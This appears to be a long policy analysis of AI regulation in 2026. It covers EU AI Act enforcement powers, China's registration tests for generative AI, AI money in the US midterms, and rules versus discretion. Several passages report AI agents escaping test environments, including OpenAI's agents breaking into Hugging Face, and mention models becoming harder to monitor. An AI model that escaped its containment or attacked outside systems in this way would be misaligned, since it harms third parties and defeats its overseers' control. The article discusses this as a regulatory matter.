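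If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can conduct its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of national representatives. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from the scientific panel (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*). The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code (European Commission, *Article 92*). MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would extend this access to the weights and the infrastructure that hosts them. By contrast, CAISI and UK AISI have generally tested models with the developer's agreement.

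*Article 93* allows the European Commission to request that a provider comply with its general duties, reduce a risk, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the provider offers commitments that would deal with the risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Anthropic's June agreement with the Commerce Department had a similar result, but Article 93 sets out the procedure in advance.

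Article 93 gives the Commission broad discretion. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about that risk, but the clause on withdrawal and recall has no such condition of its own. Read literally, the article requires more evidence to demand a better filter than to demand that a model be withdrawn. A court would probably expect strong evidence anyway, because every measure has to be "necessary and appropriate". But the article doesn't specify a test score, capability or amount of harm that would justify withdrawal.

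Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that breaks its duties, gives misleading answers, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a request to withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to companies with a turnover above €500 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet above €9 billion. By comparison, the highest penalty under California's SB 53 is $1 million per violation.

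Developers also have protections that Anthropic lacked in June. The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and hear its reply before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. For other measures, Article 94 of the Act borrows rules from EU product law that require officials to state their grounds and normally to give a company at least ten working days to respond. Officials can act without waiting in an emergency, so a very fast European order is conceivable, but the company would still know the reasons and where to appeal.

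The AI Office may be too small to use these powers often. It had 145 staff, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The Commission has asked for 38 more staff in the 2027 budget. A report by the advocacy group Pour Demain, cited by Christoph, recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone.

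### How companies and governments shaped the rules

The part of the Act on general-purpose models was nearly dropped during negotiations. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers regulate themselves through codes of conduct. France had a national champion to protect in Mistral, as Germany did in Aleph Alpha, and both companies had argued against strict rules on models. The final law kept binding duties but left most of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts wrote with comments from developers, campaigners and academics.

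Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the law, while others have to show this another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on transparency and copyright. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act.

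The law binds Meta whether or not it signs the code of practice. Christoph notes that, under the Commission's guidelines, signatories can expect more trust and other companies more questions. This helps a small office decide which companies to examine, but it also rewards companies for signing, before anyone has checked whether they keep their promises.

European companies as well as American ones pressed for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission to pause the Act for two years. The Commission refused, but that November it proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028 (Help Net Security, *EU begins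 enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

The powers over general-purpose models started on time, which suggests that lobbyists could not block every rule they opposed. These powers may have avoided delay partly because the code of practice for models was already finished, while the high-risk rules depended on technical standards that weren't ready. The high-risk rules also affect thousands of ordinary European businesses, whereas the model rules apply to a few developers, most of them American.

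That creates a different problem, because the US government defends those developers. In July, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a separate competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and said it would pay "a very big price". Officials who later consider withdrawing an American model will also have to consider the risk of tariffs. There is no public evidence that this has affected a decision under the AI Act, but the Commission would be unlikely to admit it if it had.

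### The first test

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face a few weeks before the Commission could enforce anything. The Digital SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, complained to Soares that Europe had responded with "silence".

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models were also asked about their additional duties. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, told Henning, in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, that the Commission wanted to know how developers would stop people or AI from stealing a model. The Commission also asked how much access they gave outside testers and how they monitored a model after release. Some leading developers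 received no request because they were already in close talks with the office. More than 30 companies received a separate set of questions on copyright.

Virkkunen didn't say which developers had received the safety questions. In October, Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, and that the AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the office asked whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. By November the Commission had followed up with questions about how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

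Bloomberg reported on December 4, citing unnamed people, that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open in December or slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

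### Whether the Act reaches a test that went wrong

Both companies may have a good defence. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market", and a separate article of the Act excludes such research from the law's scope. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly" doesn't apply to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape from a test as putting an agent into service.

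An unnamed Commission official said the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act in the testing phase, but could once a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of the Euronews report, the Commission compared this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for having a law that covers escapes, but a weaker one that the Act covers them, because the Act's duties start when a company supplies a model, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by attacking it.

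The Commission's better argument is that the exclusion covers research only before a model goes on the market, so it may not cover tests of a model already on sale. According to Soares, two OpenAI models powered the agent that broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 went on general release in the week the incident began, and Anthropic had already given Mythos 5 to vetted organisations, some of them outside the United States. If the Commission can show that either company was testing a model it already supplied in Europe, that company's claim to the research exemption looks much weaker. This depends on which models were involved and on exact dates, which may be one reason the Commission keeps asking for details.

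People familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the incidents could also count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Euractiv, Henning's outlet, reported that OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act. That could weaken any argument OpenAI might make that the Act doesn't apply, though the company may have reported the attack as a precaution.

The developers' duties already applied in July, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, and a company would surely argue that it can't be punished for what it did before then.

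The Chinese lawyer Zhang Ying argues that the gap exists because the law's drafters thought of a model as a finished product and tied the developer's duties to its launch. Zhang's commentary appears in Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Virkkunen disagrees that Europe needs new law, and in October she called the existing rules adequate for rogue agents, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026).

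### Whether Europe has restricted anything

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly restricted, withdrawn or recalled any model under the Act, and had not fined a developer. The only known government action in 2026 that cut European users off from a frontier model was a US government order, which led to the loss of Fable 5 in June.

Four months is a short time for an EU regulator. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In that law's first year, the Commission opened cases against several large companies but fined none of them. He thinks those cases still changed how platforms behaved. The AI Office's private talks with developers may also have led a company to strengthen a safeguard or delay a launch without outsiders knowing.

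A recall is also a poor fit for these incidents, because taking a model away from customers doesn't repair a badly isolated test network. Binding commitments on how the companies contain their tests would address the problem more directly, and Article 93 allows them where a company offers them. A fine would punish the failure and perhaps discourage others. Ending the cases with commitments or a fine wouldn't show that the Commission was afraid to order a recall, its strongest power. A model that is dangerous in the hands of ordinary users would be a much better test of its willingness to do so, but the Commission hasn't publicly identified one so far.

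### Registration in China

Chinese officials decide whether to allow a generative AI service before it opens to the public. The main rules are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, which China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued with six other agencies in July 2023. A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people has to pass a security assessment and register. In practice, this covers nearly every general chatbot.

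Chinese companies and academics won concessions too. A draft from April 2023 would have covered research and required everything a model generated to be true and accurate, which no developer could have guaranteed. The final version exempts research and services that the public in mainland China can't use, and calls for developers to take effective measures to improve accuracy.

To register, a developer assesses its own model or hires someone to do so. It sends the results to the provincial office of the CAC, along with information about its training data, blocked keywords and test questions. Local officials test the model before passing the application to Beijing. Baidu's Ernie Bot was among the first services to be registered, in August 2023, and by the end of March 2025 the CAC had registered 346. Companies that build an app on a model someone else has registered follow a simpler local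 procedure.

The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on November 1, 2025. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard, but a developer that needs the CAC's approval has little reason to ignore it. It describes 31 risks and sets these minimums:

| What the test checks | Questions in the bank | Questions sampled | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
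| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The last row exists because a model could pass the second test by refusing every question. Its questions include ones about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups, so a developer can't pass by making its model avoid politics.

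Under the standard, a developer also shouldn't collect training data from a source if more than 5% of a sample is illegal or harmful. Reviewers then check at least 4,000 items of the training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable.

### What the Chinese test measures

Most of the 31 risks concern what a model might output. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", including subverting state power, harming the country's image, promoting separatism, and spreading violent or obscene material. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, sex or age. The others cover commercial misconduct, infringements of rights such as privacy, and answers too unreliable for uses like medicine.

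The test has little to do with the abilities that frightened American officials. It doesn't measure whether a model can write a working exploit, help a novice make a pathogen or break out of a test environment. A technical document published in February 2024, before the standard, directed developers to watch for models that could deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware and biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for any of these.

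The pass marks would also make little sense for such dangers, because one complete answer could be enough for someone to make a weapon. A model that answers one question in twenty unacceptably should pass the first test almost every time, since it would average 950 acceptable answers out of 1,000 and needs only 900. A government worried about embarrassing or illegal speech can tolerate that failure rate and remove the worst answers later.

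The test may also shape models that people use outside China. Kimi K2 Thinking echoed Communist Party talking points more often in Chinese than in English. Training to satisfy Chinese officials could explain this, though some of the difference could come from the mix of views in Chinese-language training data.

Registration has restricted AI products. In June 2025 the CAC announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 of them in the first stage of a campaign against misuse, whose targets included unregistered services. Most were small apps, not frontier models. The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they do not clearly cover weights that a company publishes for anyone in the world to download. Moonshot could therefore have a registered chatbot in China and still release Kimi K3 without any official having tested the model's hacking ability.

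### The November statements

Chinese officials have begun to discuss dangers that registration doesn't cover. On November 3, 2026, China's economic planning agency announced that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. The same month, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet that authoritative, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*.

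Officials can learn from an essay in *Qiushi* which worries the party considers respectable, but the essay doesn't bind developers. The planning agency's promise follows earlier plans by China's cabinet, which put an AI law on its legislative agenda for 2023 and 2024 but didn't produce one. The October proposal for export controls on AI hacking tools is more specific than either statement, and it would be a much bigger change because it concerns what a model can do. If Beijing adopts a version that covers published weights, Chinese developers could need permission for releases they now decide on themselves.

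### How the two systems compare

| | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the rules | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Offering the public in mainland China a service that could influence opinion |
| What officials look at | Dangerous capabilities and how the developer manages them | The content of answers and training data |
| When they can stop a model | Mainly once it is on the market | Before it opens to the public |
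| Published pass mark | None | Yes, for each test |
| Strongest measure | Recall, with fines of up to 3% of turnover | Refusing registration or suspending the service |

A European developer can predict almost exactly whether the strict rules will cover its model, since it knows how much computing power it plans to use. It has no such way to predict what would lead the Commission to withdraw the model, because the Act describes the officials, the steps and the company's rights in detail but leaves that judgement open. This may be unavoidable when tests of dangerous abilities go out of date within months. If the Act had set a threshold score for exploit writing in 2024, every leading model would probably exceed it by now.

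A developer can meet every numerical requirement in China's written test and still fail, which makes the test less predictable than it looks. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that an AI company in Hangzhou failed the first time and never got a clear reason. The company asked other companies, guessed what was wrong, adjusted its model and passed on the second attempt, in a process that took months. Officials choose their own questions when they test a model, and what counts as an acceptable answer about politics can change with the news. A Chinese company that disagrees with the result is also in a weak position to sue the regulator.

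Officials in both systems therefore keep some discretion, but they exercise it at different stages. In Europe they do so late, after a company has answered questions and perhaps allowed an evaluation. The company can challenge the result in court, where the Commission would have to defend its reasons. In China they do so before launch, when the company has no customers to complain on its behalf and every week of delay helps its competitors. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-5.6, except that it had no pass marks to aim for.

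## The 2026 US elections: campaign money, lobbying and public opinion

On November 3, 2026, a few months after the US government began restricting frontier models, voters gave Democrats large majorities in both houses of Congress. It was the first general election in which AI companies, their investors and their critics spent heavily on candidates, so it offers some indirect evidence of whether money and public opinion affect decisions about AI models. The evidence is indirect because the campaigns argued much more about data centres (the buildings full of computers that train and run AI) than about what a model can do or who may use it.

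### What each side spent

Companies must report what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million for 2025, up from $1.76 million for OpenAI and $720,000 for Anthropic in 2024. Meta, which lobbies on much besides AI, reported about $26 million. A Bloomberg reporter quoted by Xinhua, China's state news agency, said AI companies were among the groups whose lobbying spending grew fastest in 2026.

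These totals barely reflect the contacts that mattered most in May and June. A chief executive who phones the White House generally doesn't count as a lobbyist unless he spends at least a fifth of his working time lobbying, and the call costs almost nothing. A spending report would therefore show almost no trace of the calls that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg made before Trump postponed his executive order, or of the Amazon call before the order against Anthropic.

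Campaign money is easier to trace. Most of it went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on advertising for or against candidates as long as they don't coordinate with them. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) puts spending by AI-focused super PACs at $72.3 million, based on federal election filings up to November 6. Groups that favour light regulation spent $27.9 million of this. Groups that want stronger safety rules or to reduce the industry's political power spent $44.4 million, about 60% more.

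| Network | Main sources of money | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | One federal law that overrides state AI laws |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Binding rules for frontier developers |
| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI company employees, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a liability for candidates |

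This was partly a fight within the industry, since Anthropic was the largest named donor on the safety side. Its donation, like its support for Trump's May draft, is consistent with both sincere concern about safety and commercial interest.

Some published totals are much larger. Xinhua cites a Washington Post count of more than $185 million from AI giants. That count includes advertising about regulation in general and perhaps money that donors had committed but the groups had not spent. Leading the Future announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in 2025 and finished the election with more than $20 million in hand. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) combines AI and cryptocurrency spending. Cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $170 million, which leaves roughly $80 million for AI, close to Gage's figure.

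### South Carolina, Ohio and Florida

Leading the Future's network spent more on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, than on any other general-election candidate. It spent $3.2 million according to election filings, or $4.8 million according to press reports. Graham lost to the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) quotes Public First as calling the network's losses "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts". Public First has an incentive to describe the result this way, because its influence grows if politicians believe it.

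In Ohio's Senate race, Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, beat the Republican Jon Husted by about five points. Brown's advertisements called Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio". Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together also targeted Husted, while the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million trying to keep Brown out of the Senate. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) recounts an August memo from the Republicans' own Senate campaign committee that reportedly described data centres as an anchor around Husted's neck. The memo is better evidence than anything written after the result, because the committee wanted Husted to win and had no reason to flatter critics of data centres.

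The two main networks backed opposing candidates in Florida's 25th congressional district. Leading the Future, the industry's network, supported Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat, while Public First, on the safety side, supported his Republican opponent. Moskowitz won, although the industry's critics claimed an overwhelming victory that year.

Party explains these results better than AI money does. Gage names nine Public First candidates: four Democrats who won, four Republicans who lost, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, a Republican who won. The three Leading the Future candidates who lost competitive races were all Republicans, and Moskowitz is a Democrat. Predicting a Democratic win in every race would have given the right result for 12 of these 13 candidates.

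The two groups that set out to punish the industry's allies claimed 11 wins from 11 targets. That count includes Husted twice because both groups opposed him. Gage also warns that most of the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. The exception was Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, whose defeat is harder to attribute to his party's gains, but that was only one race.

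Win rates can also make a group look more effective than it is if it mostly backs safe candidates. Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC, advertised a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. Leading the Future also won mostly in safe seats.

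One of Public First's winners, Scott Wiener, could affect AI policy directly. He wrote California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and won the San Francisco seat in Congress long held by Nancy Pelosi. He was already well known in the city and would have been a strong candidate without Public First's money.

### Whether AI decided any votes

The day after the election, Hashim wrote in the AI newsletter Transformer that AI did not seem to have decided people's votes, except in certain local races and ballot measures (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). Several other journalists thought AI had more influence. Chow argued that anger over data centres helped Democrats win (*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026), and Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) cited the exit polls. The polls conflict because pollsters asked different questions.

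| Survey | What voters had to answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| NBC News exit poll | How big a factor AI and data centres were in their vote for Congress | 56% crucial or major |
| AP Voter Poll | Whether AI data centres were crucial | About 25% crucial |
| TrueDot, late October | Which of 15 issues was most important to their vote | 3% data centres |
| Cygnal, after the election | What drove their vote | 1% AI |
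| New York Times/Siena, October | Their most important issue, in their own words | Under 0.5% AI or data centres |

Most of these are serious surveys. The AP poll covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, according to PBS News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). But a voter can call many issues crucial. In the NBC poll, 90% gave that much weight to government corruption and 89% to the cost of living. AI and data centres also ranked well behind the war in Iran and immigration enforcement. When voters could choose only one issue, almost nobody chose AI. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) made this point before the vote, using the Times/Siena result.

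TrueDot also tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting 1,952 registered voters into two groups. It asked one group how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% answered "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other group whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33% said they had. Chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than four or five points between groups of that size, so the wording accounts for most of the 24-point difference. OpenAI paid for the survey and might welcome the lower number, but the random split makes the result hard to manipulate.

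The local ballot measures are the best evidence that the issue influenced some votes. Lundry counted 47 measures on data centres, and the side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with 73% of about 260,000 votes. By other counts, it won 40 of 41. In the CBS News exit poll, 62% of Republicans and 87% of Democrats opposed a data centre in their own community.

These votes are weak evidence of what people think about frontier models. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centres, higher electricity bills came first at 23%, ahead of harms from AI at 15%. Voters can reject a data centre without having an opinion on whether the government should have delayed GPT-5.6. A later article, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026), suggested that AI mattered through other issues, such as the economy, corruption and a sense that government serves the wealthy. That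 seems likely, but it makes AI's separate effect almost impossible to measure.

Hashim's judgement fits the evidence best, though an issue can matter in a close race even if few voters rank it first. If data centres changed the minds of 2% of Ohio's voters, that would be a large part of Brown's margin but would barely show in a national poll.

### What people say they want

Large majorities of Americans favour rules for AI when asked directly. Gallup and a think tank, the Special Competitive Studies Project, surveyed 3,128 adults in April and May 2025. In that survey, 80% preferred to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules. About seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Another poll, which came up in the May dispute over Trump's order, found that 87%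 of Republicans supported a power to block models. A campaign group produced that poll, so it deserves more caution than Gallup's numbers.

People don't much trust either companies or the government on AI. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 adults in August 2024, 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Even so, 58% worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried that it would go too far. Distrust of both companies and the government is consistent with the preference for independent testers.

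These surveys predate Mythos Preview and the attack on Hugging Face. More recent polling suggests that AI remains unpopular but that neither party has majority support on the issue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Coming AI Backlash* cites a survey in which 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones. Pew Research Center surveyed adults from July 6 to 12, 2026, and found that 51% agreed with neither party on AI policy.

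Answers about trust depend heavily on wording too. Saunders, in *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, cites November 2025 polling on net favourability, the share of people who like something minus the share who dislike it. Seven of the largest technology companies averaged +34 when pollsters named them individually, but "Big Tech" scored −2. Politicians may therefore find more support for attacking the industry in general than for attacking a company whose products people use every day.

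### Why a large majority can count for little

Ranking issues is closer to voting than agreeing with a measure is, because it forces respondents to choose between, say, AI safety and grocery prices. In an October Pew survey, 84% of registered voters called the economy very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*). Xinhua cites a recent Pew ranking in which AI came 11th of 16 issues.

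A politician can lose votes by backing a popular policy if its opponents are more likely to change their vote over it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 800 of every 1,000 voters want the government to test models before release, and 1% of them would change their vote over it. The other 200 disagree, and 5% of them would change theirs, perhaps because they work in the industry. A politician who backs testing would gain eight votes and lose ten. The loss could be larger if the opponents can also pay for advertising.

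AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in Cygnal's poll, but when the firm asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, the same voters put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies, according to Cygnal's founder in Mills (2026), *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living. That same month, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and the White House objected to wider access to it. Officials who dealt with the model that spring therefore had little reason to expect voters to reward or punish them for what they did.

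By the autumn, politicians were treating the issue as more important. Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to an analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). Governors Greg Abbott of Texas, who lost his seat, and Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who kept his, became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached.

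Politicians can also read more into an election result than voters meant. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat sponsoring one of the bills to regulate frontier AI, treats the election as a vote for guardrails on AI. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, argues that her party can't wait until 2028 to deliver those guardrails. The polls support her claim that voters want rules for AI, but not her view that the election was about such rules. Her view may still affect policy, because members of Congress act on what they believe voters want.

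### How influence works

Donations seem to buy access more reliably than votes. In 2003, Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder reviewed about 40 studies of campaign contributions and votes in Congress. In roughly three-quarters of the results, contributions had no statistically significant effect or were associated with votes against the donor's interest. In an experiment published in 2016, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman worked with a political group that asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. The group told some offices, chosen at random, that the people who wanted to attend were donors, and described them to the other offices only as constituents. Members and senior staff made themselves available three to four times as often when they were told the attendees were donors.

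The threat of campaign spending can influence lawmakers as much as the spending itself. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency industry's power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of its super PACs, so the industry loses power when the candidates they back lose competitive races. Hashim expects members of Congress to fear AI industry money less for the same reason. But Leading the Future still has $20 million unspent and says it is preparing for 2028, so cautious incumbents may still avoid opposing it.

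Companies can also influence officials by knowing things the government doesn't. Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in 2006 that lobbying mostly works as a subsidy, in which lobbyists give research and drafting help to legislators who already agree with them. A company can benefit without changing anyone's mind, because the help lets its allies get more done. Frontier AI is an extreme case because developers have the models, the computing power and many of the people who understand the technology. During the review of GPT-5.6, for example, officials put their questions to OpenAI's own experts. Officials need this help, but it lets companies shape which risks the government notices.

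Personal access seems to have mattered most in May, when Trump postponed his order after Sacks and others called him. Sacks's network is also involved in campaign finance. Irwin and colleagues report that the directors of Innovation Council Action, a pro-AI political group, include executives at Sacks's venture capital firm and an apparent political consultant who oversees Vice President JD Vance's relations with donors. These positions give the directors a way to reach the administration, but aren't evidence of what anyone asked for or received.

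The value of connections like these can be measured in lobbyists' revenue. In a 2012 study, Jordi Blanes i Vidal, Mirko Draca and Christian Fons-Rosen followed lobbyists who had once worked for a senator. When the senator left office, the lobbyists' revenue fell by 24% on average. They knew as much about policy as before, so clients must have been paying for the connection. AI may differ somewhat because people who move between government and the laboratories often have rare technical knowledge. A rule that stopped them from moving would leave the government with fewer people able to evaluate a model.

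The threat of losing to China is an unusually useful argument for companies. It appeals to officials who don't care about any company's profits, and it is hard to disprove because the harm is in the future and depends on what Chinese developers do next. Trump gave this reason when he postponed the May signing, though he may already have been inclined to agree. The same fear helped justify barring foreigners from Fable 5, a restriction no American developer had publicly requested.

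### Whether policy follows opinion or organised interests

The best-known study of how public opinion and interest groups affect US federal policy is by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes. For each one, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and people near the top of the income distribution, recorded where major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. Middle-income people's views predicted policy when considered alone, but their effect fell to almost nothing once Gilens and Page accounted for the views of the affluent and the interest groups. The government adopted about 45% of changes that four in five affluent people supported, but only 18% of those that one in five supported.

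Critics argued that the method could easily miss the influence of the middle class. Omar Bashir (2015) pointed out that the two income groups mostly agree, so their effects are hard to separate statistically, and a model may attribute all of the influence to one group. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) went back to the same data and found only 185 cases in which a majority of the middle and a majority of the rich wanted different things. The rich got their way in just 53% of them. Gilens replied that a group doesn't have much power of its own if it usually gets what it wants because richer people want it too. That is a fair point, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that ordinary opinion has no effect.

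For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues chose 98 issues at random from those lobbyists were working on, interviewed more than 300 people and followed each issue for about four years. The side with more money won only slightly more often than the other. On most issues policy didn't change, which helped whichever side was defending existing policy. The weak link between money and policy change doesn't mean money has no influence, because rich groups may have won their biggest victories earlier, when they shaped the policies they were now defending.

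Public attention also affects policy. Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips (2012) compared 39 policies across the American states with estimates of local opinion. Policy matched what the majority wanted only about half the time, but it followed opinion more closely on prominent issues. Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compared corporate takeover rules in several rich countries and found that business usually wins when an issue is technical and voters aren't watching, but loses much of its advantage once they start to.

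Voters are now clearly paying attention to data centres. The review of frontier models is still quiet politics. The government has briefed the companies on its framework but has not published it, and few voters could describe it. Culpepper's findings suggest that the industry will keep losing votes over data centres but retain much more influence over how officials test and release models, though an alarming incident could quickly change that.

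Most of this research concerns legislatures, but the restrictions of 2026 came from the executive branch. A bill gives the public, donors and lobbyists months to act. Lutnick's letter took less than a day, so only people who could already get a senior official on the phone had time to act. Existing policy usually favors opponents of an AI restriction, who can win by blocking a bill. Once Commerce had issued the letter, existing policy worked against the developer, because Fable 5 would stay offline unless the policy changed.

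## Written rules or case-by-case discretion

In 2026, US officials decided case by case whether to restrict a model, with no published test for when to do so. By December, members of Congress had proposed three major bills that would write at least part of a test into law. Lawyers and economists have studied the choice between written rules and discretion in other fields for decades, and some of their results apply directly to AI models.

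The main economic text is Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, contrasts a rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles an hour, with a standard, such as a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. With a rule, lawmakers work out what speed is safe once, before anyone drives. With a standard, drivers have to guess, and a judge works it out afterwards, case by case. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard but less to use. Pure discretion is vaguer than Kaplow's standards, since drivers under a ban on unreasonable speed at least know that speed is what matters.

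### When a rule pays for itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs 100 to write and 2 each time an official applies it. Discretion costs 5 to set up, because staff must be hired and given authority, and 12 per decision, because they start each case from scratch.

| Cases decided | Cost with a rule | Cost with discretion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102 | 17 |
| 9 | 118 | 113 |
| 10 | 120 | 125 |
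| 30 | 160 | 365 |

The rule saves 10 per case compared with case-by-case discretion, so it recovers its extra starting cost of 95 by the tenth case. By the thirtieth, its total cost is less than half that of discretion.

This assumes that the rule still makes sense at the thirtieth case. If new capabilities make it obsolete after every six cases, and each new version costs 100, thirty cases need five versions. The rule then costs 560, and discretion, at 365, is the better choice. But if officials can update a threshold for 30 instead of rewriting everything, the rule costs only 280 and is again the better choice. In general, a new version is worth writing if the number of cases it will cover is more than a tenth of its cost. A legislature that wants a rule for a fast-moving technology should therefore focus more on making the rule cheap to update than on getting the first version right.

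Mistakes can matter more than any of these costs. If an outdated rule adds a 1% chance per case of an error that does 1,000 units of harm, the expected loss is 10 units per case, which cancels the saving. Errors can also cancel any saving from discretion if hurried officials make more of them than a rule would have produced.

Kaplow's reasoning favours detailed rules for reviewing models and a looser standard for shutting them down. Rules about which models need testing and how developers submit them would be used constantly, since CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. A rule about when to shut a model down would rarely apply, since no more than five US restrictions from that year are publicly known, and the cases would differ a great deal.

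Kaplow also points out that a standard can turn into something like a rule over time, as courts publish decisions and people learn what counts as unreasonable. This can't happen if officials don't disclose their reasons. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did not explain the June order, and the August review framework is still secret, so a developer can learn little from how officials treated the previous developer.

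### The case for discretion

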